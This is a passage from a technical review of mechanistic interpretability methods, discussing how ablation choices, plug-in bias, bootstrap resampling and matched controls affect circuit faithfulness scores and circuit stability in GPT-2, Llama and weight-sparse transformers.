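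The sharing rule for unimportant parents prevents this in the simplest case, where both halves feed the same node and the hypothesis treats both as unimportant. They then get the same random input, and the loss stays at 4. But a researcher can get around the rule by attaching the halves to different nodes, or by treating each as important with its own equivalence class.

The parenthesis checker showed a similar effect. In the first version of claim 3, each position's input to head 2.1 came from one string, and the loss was 0.97. The researchers then split this input into parts and drew them from different strings. The loss fell to 0.81 with two parts and 0.69 with four, although the hypothesis had become more specific. Mixing the parts appears to have diluted the false signs of failure that had raised the loss. With 2,000 runs per version, the second drop is about 3.6 standard errors, so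 it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers did not consider this improvement legitimate. They suggested letting an adversary require certain parts to come from the same input whenever the hypothesis also permits that. For claim 3, the adversary would put all the parts back together, and the loss would return to 0.97. In the polysemantic example, the loss would return to 4.

### One circuit, many scores

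*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* leaves out tests on treeified networks because the number of paths often makes them intractable. Instead it runs many versions of simpler ablations. Its main case is the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct answer is "Mary".

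The score is the difference between the model's outputs for the right and wrong names after ablation, as a percentage of the same difference in the intact model. The original study reported 87% after mean-ablating every component outside the circuit, treating each word position separately. It computed the means from prompts with three different names, using about seven examples per sentence template.

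Changing the details moved the score in the following ways:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Resample activations instead of using means | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate every word position outside the circuit's components | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the means | Higher at each step |
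| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing two averages | Substantially higher |

The median score was well over 100% when the test used connections and separate word positions, which is closest to how the original study described the circuit. All these versions test the same circuit in the same model, so the differences come from the estimand, the estimator or both. A reader who saw only one percentage couldn't tell how much of it was due to the choice of test.

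The rise in score with the number of prompts fits plug-in bias. We think it may also have the same cause as the lower scores for resampling. A mean computed from one prompt is a resampled activation, so the test gradually changes from resampling ablation to exact mean ablation as the number of prompts $M$ grows. If the leading-bias formula holds, about $1/M$ of the gap between the two scores remains, or about a seventh with seven prompts per mean.

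This doesn't prove that plug-in bias caused the rise, because an unusual set of prompts could also shift all the scores in one direction, and a larger set would reduce that error too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could draw many independent sets of each size and average the scores for each size. Plug-in bias would remain after averaging and would halve each time the set size doubled, while the errors from unusual sets would mostly cancel.

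The last row of the table involves a ratio. Suppose the intact model favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 500%, gives about 288%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

Scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. Mean ablation inserts the same values every time, so none of this spread comes from random replacements within a prompt. In the earlier notation, the spread is all $B$, and more runs on the same prompts wouldn't reduce it. The circuit matches the model on average, partly because high scores on some prompts offset low scores on others.

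*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also tests tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them computes the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so resampling it changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the information. Three automatic search methods seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because the search used resampling while the answer key was based on zero ablation. All three found the circuit perfectly when the search and the answer key used the same ablation.

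### How stable are the circuits themselves?

A score can be precise for a given circuit even if the search would have found a different circuit on other data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026) measures how much the circuit found by the search varies with the data. It covers GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three tasks: completing names, making verbs agree with subjects, and completing a range of years.

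The search begins by scoring every connection. A connection's exact score on one input is the change in the model's output when the connection's value is replaced with its value from an altered input. Computing this for every connection takes very many forward passes, so the paper does it only for GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes less computation. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the output, treating the network as linear over that change.

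The standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean for exact scores and often exceeded the mean for EAP scores. The standard deviations of EAP scores were generally lower than those of exact scores, but their means were lower by a larger factor. The approximation therefore appears to have both a bias and a poor signal-to-noise ratio.

Averaging over inputs reduces the scatter. With 100 inputs, a connection whose standard deviation is half its mean has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Errors this small can still cause mistakes when the search has to include or exclude each connection. Suppose two connections have true means that differ by 5%, and the circuit has room for only one. With independent standard errors of 5% each, the search ranks them wrongly about 24% of the time, and with standard errors of 10%, about 36% of the time.

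To see how much the circuits changed, the researchers made 100 bootstrap datasets for each setting and repeated the whole search on each one. They compared pairs of circuits using the overlap measure described earlier, which is 1 for identical circuits. The searches used a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs. Averages over all models and tasks were:

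| How the data changed | Mean overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections.

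The bootstrap gave a lower overlap than new datasets, which is surprising because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size. The paper suggests that individual connections are sensitive to sampling noise while the general mechanism is more stable, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. Some other difference between the two conditions, such as dataset size, may be responsible.

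The paper tentatively proposes that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their connections. The threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Two six-connection circuits that differ in one connection share five of the seven connections found in either, so their overlap is 0.71, which is below the threshold. With one connection substituted, the overlap stays above 0.8 only if the circuits have at least ten connections each. Most of the name-completion circuits found in the instruction-tuned Llama had fewer than ten.

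A low overlap score can also exaggerate the difference between circuits of different sizes. On the year-completion task, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuit had 10 connections under one choice of settings and 28 under another, with an overlap of 0.086. By our calculation, the circuits shared three connections, but the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, so they reproduce the model's answers about equally well. Researchers would still describe the mechanism quite differently depending on the settings.

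All of these experiments use single-level interventions, in which no replacement leads to another draw further down, so they provide little evidence about how variance grows with the depth of a scrubbing hypothesis. They do show that when a researcher searches for a hypothesis and then scrubs it, both steps add uncertainty, and the standard error of the scrubbed loss covers only the uncertainty from scrubbing.

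### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. At equal loss, these circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models.

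Pruning freezes each deleted part at its average activation over the training data. A circuit passes if it still does the task with everything else frozen, and if deleting it from the full model badly damages performance. Because the inserted values are constants, random replacement adds no variance to the score. With averages over a large training set, the plug-in bias should also be small.

Averaging over the training data makes the test stricter in one way. Means computed from similar prompts preserve what those prompts have in common, as noted in the name-completion study, while means over all kinds of Python code in the training data preserve much less information about the task. However, holding the deleted parts constant also removes variation that could disrupt the circuit, and the pruning procedure selects circuits that do well under this kind of ablation. A circuit could therefore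 pass the test and still do poorly when the deleted parts take values from random inputs.

This bears on the researchers' argument for mean ablation, mentioned at the start, that unfamiliar activations should usually harm performance. They concede that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing's standard. We find the argument persuasive as evidence that a circuit can do the task, but weaker as evidence that the explanation accounts for everything the full model does, because freezing a component at its mean also stops it from interfering.

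The paper also has another kind of evidence, close to what the causal scrubbing co-author proposed when he lost confidence in the percentages. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that explanation is right, a longer list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full, unpruned model did often fail to close long nested lists correctly, and the same inputs also misled dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this supports the explanation without requiring anyone to decide what score is high enough, but it tests only one of the explanation's consequences.

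### Ablation strength and matched controls

Two studies from the second half of 2026 help explain why ablation scores differ. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zero, mean and resampling ablation as different strengths of one intervention. Their prompts come in pairs, one true statement and one false. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

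$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 6 on its partner. If the dataset mean is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of −0.5, and resampling a value of 3 gives 0.5. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2, which doubles the difference that ablation is meant to remove.

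Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later parts of four language models contributed to the true-or-false verdict at different doses. The contribution had a reliable linear trend between doses of −1 and 1 for 68 of 81 parts, of which 52 worked against the original neuron's signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. The response levelled off beyond −1.

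If the output depends exactly linearly on a component's value, the component's average contribution over many resampled values equals its contribution at their mean. By our calculation, resampling and mean ablation would then agree on individual components' contributions to the output, as long as all the values stay in the linear range. A non-linear loss would make the two methods differ again, and ablating many components together, as in the name-completion circuit, could do the same.

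The other study, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), examines the code and the comparison group. It audited a program that was supposed to remove one attention head at a time from GPT-2 small. The program instead set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed all the heads together. On a task of repeating a sequence of words, its results had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a corrected version, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. No confidence interval would have revealed this error, because the program was precisely estimating the effect of the wrong intervention.

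With the corrected code, Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100, which avoids the selection bias described earlier. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. In each comparison, none of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads. The rankings of all 144 heads were very similar in the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). This is compatible with the unstable circuits above, because there are far fewer heads than connections, and a ranking can be stable overall even if a few places near a cutoff change.

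It was less clear whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. Removing them damaged copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139, but removing random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts, as planned, the difference fell to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27.4% of the time. All the ablations set activations to zero, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar values instead of lost information. The study did not repeat the test with mean or resampled activations.
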